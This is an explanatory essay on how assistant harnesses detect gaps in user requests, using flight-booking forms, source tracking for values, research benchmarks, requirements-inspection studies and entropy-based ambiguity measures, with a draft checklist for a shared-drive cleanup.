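A flight-booking schema might have six slots. The origin, destination, departure date and trip type are required. The return date is required only for a return trip, and the number of passengers defaults to one. On Monday 7 December 2026, a traveller writes "Book me a flight to Boston next Friday".

| | After the request | After "Manchester" | After "The 18th, back on the 22nd" | After "Yes" |
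|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | empty | Manchester | Manchester | confirmed |
| Destination | Boston | Boston | Boston | confirmed |
| Departure date | empty (11 or 18 December) | empty (11 or 18 December) | 18 December | confirmed |
| Trip type | empty | empty | return | confirmed |
| Return date | not needed yet | not needed yet | 22 December | confirmed |
| Passengers | 1 (default) | 1 (default) | 1 (default) | confirmed |
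| Next step | ask for the origin | ask which Friday | read the form back | book |

The traveller answers two questions and approves the result. The second answer fills three slots, so the harness does not need to ask about the trip type. If the traveller replies to the read-back with "make it the 19th", the harness validates the new date and reads the form back again.

This trace assumes that the extraction step noticed both readings of "next Friday" and didn't simply write down 11 December.

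### What the form guarantees

The loop guarantees that every slot the chosen schema requires holds a validated value when the action runs, because only one line of code runs the action and the program can't reach that line while a required slot is empty. Instructing a language model to make sure it has everything doesn't guarantee this, even if the model rarely makes mistakes.

The guarantee holds only if the loop is the only route to the action, so a harness that also lets the model call the booking tool directly doesn't provide it. The guarantee is also limited to this schema. It doesn't establish that the schema suits the request, that its required slots cover everything the person cares about, or that the values are the ones the person meant.

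A system can therefore complete every field of a form that is wrong for the request. Suppose a traveller who already has a ticket for Thursday writes "Book me on the Friday flight instead". The system can fill in a new-booking form from that message and the traveller's records, and the traveller ends up with two tickets.

The right form can also depend on details within one kind of request. *ASK* (Sahay, Tekumalla and colleagues, 2025) studied product support at Amazon, where the type of charging matters for a complaint about earphone batteries and the type of connection for one about pairing. In the paper's example, a customer says their earphones have trouble connecting. A language model that has retrieved articles about wireless earphones asks a question based on them, but the customer's earphones have a wire. A form written for wireless earphones would also ask the wrong questions, and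 filling in all its slots wouldn't help.

A form never prompts for a needed slot that is missing from its schema, like the highest price here and in Duffel's form, or for one that is marked optional. Some slots, such as wheelchair assistance, are essential to only a few travellers, and making them required would mean asking every passenger.

A conditional slot, such as the return date here, avoids some of this. VoiceXML lets a developer attach a condition to any field, so that the program prompts for it only when other answers make it relevant. The developer still has to foresee the condition.

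Defaults cause a different failure, because a slot with a default is never empty. In VoiceXML, the program skips any field that starts with a value. The traveller who wrote "Book me a flight" may be bringing a partner, but the passenger slot is already set to 1, so the program doesn't ask. The Model Context Protocol also allows defaults, but recommends that applications show them in the form, where the person can change them. Showing a default makes it closer to a stated assumption than a silent one, provided the person reads it.

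Finally, a slot can hold a value that the person never gave. In VoiceXML's weather example, if a caller says only "Los Angeles", the code fills in "California" as the state because, according to a comment in the code, most of the customers are in LA. The program asks the caller to confirm the city and state before giving the forecast. But in a sample call with an experienced caller, the caller says "LA", hears "Do you ..." and interrupts with "Yes", which confirms a state that the caller had not said or heard.

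### Recording where each value came from

To track what a user has actually said, the form can store a source beside each value. Suppose a model fills in a whole booking form using the traveller's first message, the traveller's records and its own guesses. Every required slot is full, so the basic loop would go straight to the read-back. The stored sources would show that only a few of the values came from what the traveller said.

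| Slot | Value | Source | Enough for a search? | Enough for a purchase? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Boston | the traveller's words, "to Boston" | yes | yes |
| Departure date | 11 December | the model's reading of "next Friday" | yes | no |
| Origin | Manchester | home airport in the traveller's records | yes | no |
| Trip type | one way | the model's guess | yes | no |
| Passengers | 1 | the schema's default | yes | no |

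The gate can now apply a stricter rule to the purchase than to the search. Before paying, it can require that the person stated or confirmed each value. The harness can read back the unconfirmed values together, starting with the guesses, instead of asking four more questions. A single "yes" then changes their source to "confirmed by the traveller".

The harness should assign the source itself where it can. Its own code fills in values from defaults and database lookups, so it can label those directly. When the model attributes a value to the person, the harness can require a quotation and check that the words appear in one of the person's messages. This catches values with no basis in the conversation but not misreadings, since the message may contain "next Friday" and 11 December may still be the wrong date. Storing the quotation beside the value at least lets a developer reading the log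 see how the model got from one to the other.

VoiceXML has a limited version of this. It can store extra information about a field in shadow variables, such as the speech recogniser's confidence score. That score measures how well the program recognised the caller's speech, so it is of little use if the value came from the code.

A person can confirm a value without noticing that it is wrong. In the VoiceXML credit card example, the caller keys in 15 digits, the computer reads back 16, and the caller says yes. This is surely an editing mistake in the standard, but reviewers missed it, and a real caller could easily miss the extra digit too. Submitted forms have a similar weakness. In the Model Context Protocol, an accepted reply contains the submitted values, so the program receiving it can't distinguish a default that the person chose from one that the person overlooked. For a choice that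 matters, a developer can leave the field blank and require the person to fill it in.

### When code can work out what is missing

Someone has to judge which slots a booking schema requires, using either past requests or expert advice. For some problems, a program can calculate which information is required. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) builds a test from such problems, which makes it the most favourable test for rules.

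In one QuestBench example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. If *y* is the number she has now, then *y* = *x*<sub>0</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>1</sub> = 1. The problem doesn't give *x*<sub>0</sub>, the number she started with, so nobody can calculate *y*. A problem is underspecified when its rules and known values don't determine the target. A set of variables is *sufficient* if learning their values would determine it. In QuestBench's incomplete problems, the smallest sufficient set contains one variable, so one well-chosen question is enough.

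The problems come in four groups. In the logic problems, the goal is to work out from a set of rules whether an imaginary person called Alice has some property. In the planning problems, the goal is to find the shortest way to rearrange a set of blocks whose starting positions are only partly known. The other two groups are school mathematics problems, written once as equations and once in words. For each problem, the model chooses a question from a list, averaging 38 options for logic and 46 for planning. For comparison, Li and colleagues ran an ordinary search program that looks for the missing variable to a fixed depth.

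| Share of correct choices | Logic | Planning | Maths as equations | Maths in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 96.7% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 96.7% | 86.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 94.7% | 91.3% |
| Search to depth 3 | 39.0% | 5.8% | 87.4% | 86.1% |
| Search to depth 10 | 99.8% | 93.9% | 100% | 100% |

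These models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, could do the reasoning that the logic problems required. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved at least one completed version of every logic problem, but it found the right question for only 37.4% of the incomplete ones. In a separate planning test, Li and colleagues let the models answer "not sure". About 42% of the problems lacked a needed fact, but Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o gave that answer in only 1.4%, 4.6% and 0.7% of cases, respectively.

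The search can also skip questions whose answers don't matter to the current problem, whereas an ordinary form prompts for every required slot that is empty. In some of the planning problems, a block's position is unknown but the shortest plan is the same wherever the block is, so the correct choice is to ask nothing.

Newer models detect much more often that a problem is incomplete. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* extends QuestBench to problems that lack up to four facts and tests models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. On the logic problems, the models classified incomplete problems as complete only 0.6% of the time. Every problem had something missing, so the test could not measure how often the models would wrongly classify a complete problem as incomplete.

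The models were much worse at finding what was missing. When a logic problem lacked two facts, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked exactly the right pair more than 40% of the time, or exactly the right three facts more than 20% of the time. Telling them how many facts to look for helped only a little. Once they had the missing values, they answered correctly.

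The same experiments give some support to asking one question at a time. With a fixed number of questions, the models often gathered more of what they needed when they spread them over several turns, since each answer could guide the next question. But on the mathematics problems, forcing one question per turn often led models to stop early and guess. The form loop avoids that error because code decides when to stop.

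Choosing from a list is also easier than composing a question. In *MIRA-Math*, Al Bateh and Saab (2026) removed one necessary fact from each of 2,310 mathematics problems and made the models ask for it in their own words. GPT-5.1 failed to obtain the fact in 20.0% of the problems, and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 12.6%. A small language model decided whether each question matched the missing fact, so it may have rejected some good questions. Even so, the near-perfect mathematics scores in QuestBench probably overstate how well the models can ask for missing facts, because the right question was already on the list.

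None of this research tested the strongest models of late 2026, which should do better. The comparison with search also omits much of the work, because the search program received each problem already translated into variables and rules. Human annotators translated the mathematics problems, and Li and colleagues discarded those that the annotators found ambiguous or solved differently from the answer key. In an ordinary request, the gap is often in the translation. A model that can write and run code could translate a problem into rules and leave the search to a program, and most of the remaining errors would then be in the translation.

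### Why the shared drive has no ready form

An organisation could try to write a form for "Clean up the old files on the shared drive". The form might start with a menu of delete, archive and reorganise, and each option would open a further form. The deletion form could have slots for the folders, a cut-off date and the files to leave alone. Such a form would catch real gaps in the request, and an organisation that clears its drive every year should probably write one.

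Code can check that the person has typed something in the last slot, "files to leave alone", but "none" is a valid entry, and whether it is a good one depends on what is on the drive. The drive might hold a folder of signed contracts, and nobody could have put a question about that folder in the schema without knowing it was there. Reorganising is harder still, because no short list of slots can describe a drive that people can find things on.

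In QuestBench, a program can calculate what is missing because rules connect the known facts to the target, so a search can establish that one more fact would determine the target. A program can't do this for the drive, because no rules connect a cut-off date and a list of folders to a drive that its users are happy with. A designer can keep adding slots without being able to show that the list of slots is complete.

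The deletion tool's form may have only one required slot, the path of the folder to delete, so the form is complete as soon as the model picks a folder. A gate on the tool can still require that the person has named or approved each path. This rule is about where the value came from, so it works without anyone defining "clean up".

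## Choosing the items on the checklist

Requiring the person to approve each path works for deletions because one question covers every folder. Most checks need several questions, and each finds only the kind of gap that somebody thought to list. People who work in requirements engineering, the practice of writing down what a system must do, have long used such lists. A requirements document is in effect a very long request to a team of programmers, and reviewers read it for omissions and ambiguities before building starts.

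### Readers with and without a checklist

In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) tested whether a checklist helps those reviewers. They put 48 computer science graduate students into teams of three. The students read a requirements document alone for up to two hours, then met to merge their findings. One document described a water-level monitor and had 42 known faults, and the other described a car's cruise control and had 26. The researchers planted none of these faults, which included omissions, such as a missing function, and ambiguous, contradictory or wrong statements.

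Every reader received a classification of faults, and the first group received nothing else. The second group also had a checklist of detailed questions from industry, such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" In the third group, each team member followed a *scenario*, a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault: inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions.

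In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. The table shows the average share of known faults that a team found.

| | No method | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water-level monitor | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water-level monitor | 24% | 17% | 43% |
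| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

The checklist teams came last in every row. The difference between the checklist and no method was not statistically significant among the students. It was significant among the professionals, though each of their averages comes from only two teams. The meetings produced no net gain either. In their meetings, the professionals noticed 5.0% of the known faults for the first time but dropped 6.7% that a reader had already found alone.

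Porter and Votta blame the checklist's general questions. A reader who is asked "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" knows what to worry about but not how to check it, and can answer yes after a quick look. The checklist also gave all three readers the same job, so they could find the same faults and overlook the same ones. Teams using the scenarios found more faults than teams using the checklist, even though the scenarios covered only about half of the faults that the checklist did.

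The experiment can't show which feature of the scenarios helped, because the scenarios both changed the instructions and divided the work. Teams that began with scenarios also had to keep using them in the second round, so a few unusually able teams could have raised the average.

Later experiments gave mixed results. Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio, in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, used the original materials and found no benefit from scenarios. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, list five experiments of this design. Two found a clear benefit, two found none, and one found a benefit only for the cruise control document. The original researchers ran both experiments that found a clear benefit. An analysis that Regnell and colleagues cite offers two other explanations: readers in those two experiments knew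 the notation better, and cruise control was more common in American cars than in European ones. Neither explanation could be tested with the available data.

In a related method, each reader takes the viewpoint of a user, a designer or a tester and builds something from the document, such as a set of test cases. When Regnell and colleagues tried this with 30 students, those using different viewpoints didn't differ significantly in which faults they found. Fabbri, Maldonado and colleagues (2004) ran two experiments with Brazilian undergraduates, reported in *Data Analysis of the First Two PBR Replications in Readers Project*. In one of them, students using a checklist did better than those using viewpoints on one of the two documents. Ciolkowski (2009) combined the available experiments in *What do we know about perspective-based reading?* and found that teams using viewpoints did better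 than teams with no method but worse than teams with checklists, though there were strong signs of researcher bias. This would rank checklists above no method, the reverse of the Lucent result.

The evidence for scenarios is therefore weaker than the first table suggests. The case against a general checklist is a little stronger, since three of the five experiments compared one directly with no method and none of the three found that it helped. For an assistant's checklist, an easy response is to write each item as a procedure. "Is the scope clear?" becomes "List the folders that fit the description, and ask if there is more than one." Code can run the second version, and a person or model following it has to produce a list that somebody else can inspect.

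### Templates with compulsory parts

A sentence template prevents some omissions as the author writes. One widely used set of templates, EARS (the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax), supplies a few sentence structures with blanks for the author to fill in. *Automated Smell Detection and Recommendation in Natural Language Requirements* (Veizaga, Shin and Briand, 2023) uses Rimay, a stricter set derived from EARS. Every Rimay sentence must have an actor, a modal verb such as "must", and a response. It may also have a scope and a condition, and the condition's first word shows its type: "while" for a state, "when" for an event, and "where" for a feature that only some systems have.

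Leaving out a compulsory part produces a syntax error, just as an empty required slot does in a form. One of Veizaga and colleagues' examples, from a financial company, begins "When an order cancellation message is received". It leaves out who receives the message, and a programmer could guess wrongly. Rimay's own example of a condition includes both the recipient and the sender: "When System-B receives an 'email alert' from System-A".

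Templates can't detect when someone forgets an optional part. Conditions have to be optional because some requirements apply all the time, so a requirement that should apply only at night passes the check even if its author forgets to say so. The flight search form likewise couldn't detect a forgotten return journey.

A template can also allow a vague phrase in a required slot. "The assistant must clean up the old files on the shared drive" has an actor, a modal verb and a response, but it is no clearer than the original request. Veizaga and colleagues criticise EARS for allowing such unstructured and ambiguous text. Rimay restricts vocabulary as well as structure, though it keeps some free-text slots because writers sometimes need them.

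### Dictionaries and smell detectors

Vague phrases often contain recognisable words, so another approach is to search for those words. SREE, a tool for finding ambiguity, compares each requirement with a hand-built dictionary of risky words. Its makers wanted it to miss nothing, so they made the dictionary large and avoided grammatical analysis, which could make mistakes.

Later tools look for *requirement smells*, signs in the wording that a requirement may have a problem. Smella finds them with a dictionary and an analysis of word forms and parts of speech. Veizaga and colleagues built Paska, which searches for patterns in sentence structure and recommends a Rimay pattern for rewriting the requirement. Paska detects nine smells, including a missing actor and several functions combined in one requirement.

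For these tools, researchers usually report *recall*, which is another name for the detection rate, and *precision*, which is the share of flags that point to a real problem. Zakeri-Nasrabadi and Parsa (2024), in *Natural Language Requirements Testability Measurement Based on Requirement Smells*, collected the figures in the first three rows below.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
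| SREE, dictionary only | 68% | about 100% |
| SREE with added sentence patterns, railway requirements | 83% | 85% |
| Smella | 48% | 87% |
| Paska, financial requirements | 89% | 89% |

The figures in the table can't be used to rank the tools, because each comes from different documents and a different definition of a problem. The definition can affect the figure more than the tool does. Gleich and colleagues tested their detector on 100 sentences. Its precision was 34% when measured against experts' own opinions of what was ambiguous, and 97% when measured against a standard that closely followed a written guideline.

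A tool can also do worse on new documents. Zakeri-Nasrabadi and Parsa built a detector and reported that its recall was 0.33 higher than Smella's on nearly 1,000 requirements from six projects. Since recall can't exceed 1, Smella's must have averaged 67% or less there, well below its 87% in the table. Paska was tested on a large set of 2,725 requirements, but they all belong to one company. Its makers chose the nine smells after studying 1,404 requirements from the same source.

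A dictionary could flag "old", "clean up" and "next Friday" in the two example requests, but not the missing departure airport. A detector of missing parts such as Paska does a little better because it checks whether a sentence has an actor, but English grammar doesn't require a flight request to name an origin.

Some words seem clear to everyone who uses them but mean different things to different groups. An IT department may use "archive" to mean compressing files and moving them to cheap storage, while the office manager may use it to mean a folder called Archive. Zakeri-Nasrabadi and Parsa looked for such words by comparing how they are used in computing texts and in texts from ten other fields. An organisation could do this for its own vocabulary on a much smaller scale by asking two departments to define the same twenty words.

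### The argument for recall

Luitel, Hassani and Sabetzadeh (2023), in *Improving Requirements Completeness*, prioritize recall over precision, which they say requirements work often needs. They built a filter to remove useless hints about missing content, and set a higher penalty for discarding a useful hint than for keeping a useless one. An analyst can dismiss a useless hint after reading one sentence, but a gap that the tool misses may go unnoticed until somebody has built the wrong thing. Veizaga and colleagues note that problems become more expensive to fix in later phases.

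How much precision to give up for higher recall depends on how much harm a missed gap does. If a set of requirements contains 100 real gaps, a tool with the railway figures would find about 85 of them and raise about 103 flags. With SREE's own figures, it would find all 100 and raise about 147 flags. That is about 44 more flags for 15 more gaps, or about three flags per gap. If each flag leads to a question, and the question repairs any real gap, the extra recall is worth having when a missed gap does more than about three times as much harm as a question. The two pairs of figures come from different documents, so the threshold of three is only an illustration.

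Precision also depends on how common gaps are, so published figures are hard to apply to other settings. In the earlier example of 200 requests, the check stopped 78, and 60 of those had a gap, a precision of 77%. If only 20 of the 200 requests had a gap, and the detection rate and false-stop rate stayed the same, the check would catch 15 gaps and stop 27 complete requests, and its precision would fall to 36%.

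People using an assistant will tolerate fewer false flags than analysts will, because they are waiting for a result, such as a booked flight, while analysts expect to spend an afternoon reviewing flags. But a checklist item doesn't have to lead to a question for the user. If code can look up the answer, a false flag only uses some computing time, so a designer can include many such items and be much more selective about the ones that interrupt the user.

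### Using a model of the subject

Dictionaries and templates are used to examine what the author wrote. Finding something the author never mentioned requires comparing the text with another source. Luitel and colleagues distinguish *internal completeness*, which a reader can judge from the requirements alone, from *external completeness*, which requires covering everything that outside sources suggest. External completeness is always relative to those sources, which may have gaps too.

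One such source is a *domain model*, a diagram of the things in a field and how they relate. For the shared drive, it might show that each file sits in a folder and has an owner, that some files fall under a retention rule, that documents and scripts can link to files, and that a backup may exist. The request mentions files and a drive but not owners, retention rules, links or backups, so each of these is a candidate for the checklist.

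This method is attractive mainly because it finds candidates that nobody had in mind when writing the request. It also finds many that don't matter (the same model might include file formats and icon colours), so somebody still has to choose among them.

Researchers can create omissions deliberately to test whether an outside source reveals them. Arora and colleagues (2019) deleted requirements and checked whether a domain model revealed the loss. Luitel and colleagues did something similar with BERT, an early language model. They withheld part of each of 40 specifications, hid single words in the remainder, and counted how often BERT's predictions for those words included terms found only in the withheld part. In their illustration, the hidden word is "availability" and one of the predictions is "stability", which is the subject of a withheld requirement. The predictions contained useful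 hints, along with a lot of noise.

These deletion tests measure whether a hint exists, but an analyst might still overlook it. The tests also can't measure how well a source reveals a requirement that the original authors never thought of, because the researchers can delete only what those authors wrote.

### Which omissions change the result

A domain model can easily suggest fifty items, which would make a tiresome checklist. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured which kinds of missing information make the most difference to an agent that repairs software. They derived six categories of missing information from 112 badly underspecified reports of software problems and experts' notes on what each one lacked. They then checked another 50 reports and found no need for a seventh category.

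Next they had GPT-5 write three shortened versions of each of 500 reports, leaving out some of the categories of information in the original. An agent that couldn't ask questions attempted the repairs described in 700 of these 1,500 versions, and automated tests checked its work. The agent succeeded on 43.8% of the tasks with the full reports and 23.7% with the shortened ones.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues divided the effect among the categories using *Shapley values*, a method for sharing out a joint result among the things that contributed to it. This is difficult because contributions overlap. An error message helps a lot when a report contains nothing else, but less when the report already has steps for reproducing the fault. As an invented example, suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time with neither, 36% with the error message alone, 28% with the steps alone, and 40% with both.

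| Order of adding | Error message adds | Steps add |
|---|---|---|
| Error message first | 16 points | 4 points |
| Steps first | 12 points | 8 points |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 14 points | 6 points |

The two averages add up to 20 points, exactly the difference between having both and having neither. With more categories, the calculation averages over every possible order. For *n* categories, if *v*(*S*) is the success rate when the report contains the set of categories *S*, the value of category *i* is

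φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *S* runs over every set of the other categories, including the empty one. The second bracket is what *i* adds to that set, and the first is the share of orders in which exactly that set comes before *i*.

Six categories have 64 combinations, too many to test thoroughly with 700 attempts. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore trained three statistical models to predict success from the categories present, and calculated the values from the predictions. The table gives their results as weights that add up to 1, beside the share of the 112 original reports that lacked each category. The last column is the weight multiplied by that share.

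| Category | Reports lacking it | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | 65% (or 33%) | 0.340 | 0.22 (or 0.11) |
| Implementation details | 37% | 0.184 | 0.07 |
| Version and environment | 3% | 0.163 | 0.005 |
| Steps to reproduce the fault | 12% | 0.143 | 0.02 |
| Expected behaviour | 33% (or 65%) | 0.105 | 0.03 (or 0.07) |
| External references | 15% | 0.065 | 0.01 |

Two rows have alternatives because the paper's table gives 65% for error information and 33% for expected behaviour, while its text reverses them. The paper then argues that the information people most often omit isn't the information that matters most. If the table is right, error information is both the most often omitted and the most important, so it can't serve as the best example for that argument.

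An item's weight multiplied by how often reports lack the information is a better guide than the weight alone, because an item can help only with requests that lack the information. Error information ranks first by this product, whichever frequency is right. Version and environment drops from third place to last because hardly any reports lacked it. It may still belong on the checklist if code can search for a version number without bothering anyone.

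The weights are rough. Their confidence intervals overlap, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues treat the order as a trend. They averaged the size of each effect and ignored its direction, so a category that sometimes misled the agent would also score highly. They report that their statistical models were right more than 80% of the time, against 52% for always predicting the more common outcome. With a success rate of 23.7%, though, always predicting failure should be right about 76% of the time, which would make the models' advantage much smaller.

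The rewriting probably also removed too much. In the paper's worked example, GPT-5 had to hide the version, the references and the expected behaviour, but it replaced the name of the faulty software component with "a mixin" as well.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues then used the weights to train a small model to ask questions, which a simulated user answered from the full report. They also rewarded the model for asking questions that could be answered from that report. On 250 tasks, the agent's success rate was 22.4% with no questions and 36.8% with the trained model's questions, close to the 41.6% it reached with the full report. GPT-5's questions raised the rate to 35.6%, but GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions per task, compared with the small model's 3.0.

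Training without the weights lowered the success rate to 32.0%, while training without the reward for answerable questions lowered it to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. A person reporting a fault can usually answer "Which Python version?" but not a question about the order in which hidden components run. If these results carry over to other work, whoever drafts a checklist should remove the questions that the person can't answer before ranking the rest.

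The ranking won't carry over, because a shared drive has no error messages, but the method might. An organisation could take past requests that turned out well, hide one item at a time, and run an agent on a copy of the drive. Somebody would have to judge the results by hand and weigh each failure by its harm.

### A draft list for the shared drive

The request was "Clean up the old files on the shared drive." Here is a first attempt at a checklist, with each item written as something to do.

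| Item | How to check it | When to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Undo | Find out whether the system can restore a file, and for how long | It can't: show the full list of files and wait for approval |
| Action | Look for "delete", "archive" or "reorganise" in the person's own words | None appears, or more than one does: ask |
| Folders | List the folders that fit the request | The person hasn't named or approved one of them: ask |
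| "Old" | List the files that nobody has edited, those that nobody has opened, and those with a newer version | A file is on only some of the lists: leave it and mention it |
| Owner | Look up the owner of each file | Somebody else owns it: ask the owner |
| Retention | Compare each file with the organisation's retention rules | A rule protects it: leave it alone |
| Use | Search for documents and scripts that link to the file | Something links to it: leave it and mention it |

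The action comes from the required part of a sentence template, and "old" is the sort of word a dictionary would flag. The owner, retention and use items come from the domain model. The undo item is first because the answer determines whether the assistant can act on a stated assumption about "old" or must wait for approval.

Code can do almost all of the lookups. The person should get any remaining questions, probably about the action and the folders, in one message. They don't have to answer "Does anything still use these files?", which few people could.

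The list still has large gaps. It doesn't establish what the person wants the drive to look like afterwards, which no lookup could reveal. It also doesn't check whether the person is allowed to decide for everyone who uses the drive, or account for events elsewhere, such as an auditor arriving next week or a colleague on leave who was halfway through a project.

The retention check also works only on files that it can recognise. If somebody scanned a signed contract three years ago and saved it as "scan0041.pdf" in a folder called "Misc", no rule will match the name and nothing will link to it, so no item on the checklist will distinguish it from rubbish. A person or a language model could open the file and see that it was a contract.

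## How language models are made to flag gaps

Language models mostly answer a request as given unless something makes them look for gaps. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) gave ambiguous queries to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two smaller open models, with no hint that anything was unclear. The models tended to attempt a solution in the first turn and often made wrong assumptions. Even tests published in autumn 2026, like this one, used models from the first half of the year or earlier, so the newest models may behave differently.

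A developer who wants to use a model as a check therefore has to elicit its judgement. The available methods differ in what they measure and how many model calls they need.

### Asking whether anything is unclear

The method that uses the least compute is *introspection*, which takes one extra model call. The harness sends the request to the model with an instruction to list anything unclear, then passes the resulting questions to the person.

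The wording of the instruction affects which gaps a model finds. In *Two Surfaces of Ambiguity*, Liu and Erdelt (2026) told models to list every ambiguity they could identify in requests for database queries. When the researchers tried an instruction that pointed towards the user's intention, the models found far fewer of the technical choices that the requests left open.

The other text a model reads also affects whether it flags a gap. In Su and Cardie's experiment with older models, adding retrieved passages to a question made most models more inclined to judge it clear. This reduced mistaken flags on clear questions, but the models became no better at recognising ambiguous ones, and some became worse. The passages seem to have acted as a sign that the question had an answer. An agent that has just read twenty documents about flights to Boston may likewise be more inclined to treat the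 user's request as clear.

Compared with human annotators, the models also attributed ambiguity to shared names too often and to unclear scope too rarely. An example of unclear scope is "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", where the answer could be a continent or a single battle. A developer could add a question about scope to the instruction, so that the model's introspection would partly follow a checklist.

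### Sampling answers and looking for disagreement

Another method looks for disagreement among the model's answers instead of asking it about the request. The harness sends the request to the model ten times, with the *temperature* (a setting that controls how much the output varies) high enough to allow different answers, then groups the answers that mean the same thing. If seven runs book 11 December and three book the 18th, the disagreement suggests that "next Friday" was unclear. This takes ten calls, plus whatever the grouping needs.

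But disagreement can have other causes. The model may not know the answer, as in the earlier US Open example. A model with no access to fares, for instance, may give ten different prices for the same flight. Researchers call this *epistemic* uncertainty, and call uncertainty from an unclear request *aleatoric*. Answers can also vary because several are right. If "Name an animal that lives in the desert" has *N* equally good answers, a well-informed model might give each a probability of 1/*N*. A measure based on the negative logarithm of that probability then comes to log *N*, so it rises with the number of correct answers even though the request leaves nothing out.

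The opposite error is more dangerous. A model may choose 11 December in all ten runs because its training favours that reading. The harness detects no disagreement, and a traveller who meant the 18th gets the wrong ticket. The model's confidence applies to its answer under its own reading of the question, and is little evidence that the person meant the question that way.

*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) applied 16 measures of uncertainty to five models, using 539 factual questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several right answers, and one with a key detail removed. The newest model was GPT-4.1, so the results describe older models. Measured uncertainty rose when several answers were right. When a detail was missing, the models usually picked a reading and answered, and their measured uncertainty was lower than for clear questions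 that they got wrong.

The researchers scored each measure by how well it ranked good responses above bad ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The best measure scored 0.64 on the clear questions, but none scored above 0.45 when the incomplete questions were mixed in.

### Measuring disagreement about what the person wants

Zhang and Choi tried to separate the two kinds of uncertainty by sampling the person's possible intentions instead of the model's answers. In their method, Intent-Sim, the model first writes a clarifying question. It then plays the person and answers that question ten times. A small language classifier groups replies with the same meaning, and code calculates the *entropy* of the groups, a measure of how evenly the replies are spread:

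H = −Σ<sub>i</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of replies in group *i*. The result is in bits. Suppose the model reads "Clean up the old files on the shared drive", asks "What should I do with the old files?", and gives these invented replies:

| Simulated reply | Count | *p* | −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 6 | 0.6 | 0.442 |
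| Archive them | 3 | 0.3 | 0.521 |
| Reorganise them | 1 | 0.1 | 0.332 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.295 |

Ten identical replies would have an entropy of 0 bits, and an even split between two groups would have 1 bit. In one of Zhang and Choi's examples, a translator must decide whether "trunk" means part of a car or a large box. The replies split 60 to 40, which is 0.97 bits. In another, someone asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, and the replies split 80 to 20 between awards won and nominations, which is 0.72 bits. A harness with a threshold of 0.9 bits would ask about the trunk and assume the user meant awards won. Zhang and Choi instead ranked all the requests by entropy and clarified the top 10, 20 or 30%, which suits a designer who knows how many questions users will tolerate.

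Entropy doesn't measure harm, so the shares *p<sub>i</sub>* are more useful as inputs to the earlier cost calculation than as a trigger on their own. They also leave out any reading the model doesn't generate.

Intent-Sim needs 11 model calls before grouping, and it performed weakly with GPT-3 and Llama 2. Zhang and Choi measured its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a request that would benefit from clarification above one that wouldn't. It scored between 50% and 63%, compared with 50% for random guessing, though it was the best of four methods in four of six settings.

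Later researchers looked for a way to use the same idea that needed fewer resources. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) had already proposed writing several clarified versions of a request, answering each, and comparing the answers. This method measures ambiguity as the entropy of all the answers together minus the average entropy of the answers within each version. If two readings are equally likely and each has its own definite answer, the ambiguity is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

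Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Answers to Interpretations* that the answers are unnecessary. In the case just described, the result is the entropy of the two readings, which the harness could have calculated before answering anything. In other cases the answers distort the result. If a model can answer correctly for only one reading, it may repeat that answer for the other, and the calculation then gives 0 bits for a request with two meanings. A model may also give different answers to two rewordings of the same reading, which makes a clear request look ambiguous.

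One method has the model list the possible readings of a question, merge those that mean the same, and estimate how likely each is, in up to three calls. Averaged over three sets of questions and models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 63.3%, against 60.9% for the best method that used answers. It is still not a very good detector, but it produced far less text on database questions, with 196 tokens (the word fragments that models write in) per question against 5,073 for the older method. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on factual questions, the full method scored 71.5%, while just asking the model how ambiguous the question was scored 66.7%.

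Skipping the answers can also cause needless questions. "What is the tallest building in the world?" could mean height to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, among other readings, but the answer may be the same building for all of them. Nahum and colleagues still count the question as ambiguous because a later question might depend on which reading was meant. Someone who only wanted the building's name would count a request for clarification as a false stop.

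### Training a model to ask

A developer can also train a model on examples of when to ask. Nandi, Agarwal and colleagues did this for customer service at an online retailer in *Scaling Intent Understanding* (2026). They had plenty of clear messages labelled with the customer's purpose but few ambiguous ones, so they had a large model edit clear messages until each could fit two or more purposes. Two large models then acted out the conversation, one as the assistant and one as a customer who had the clear version of the message. The researchers kept the best conversations and trained small models on them.

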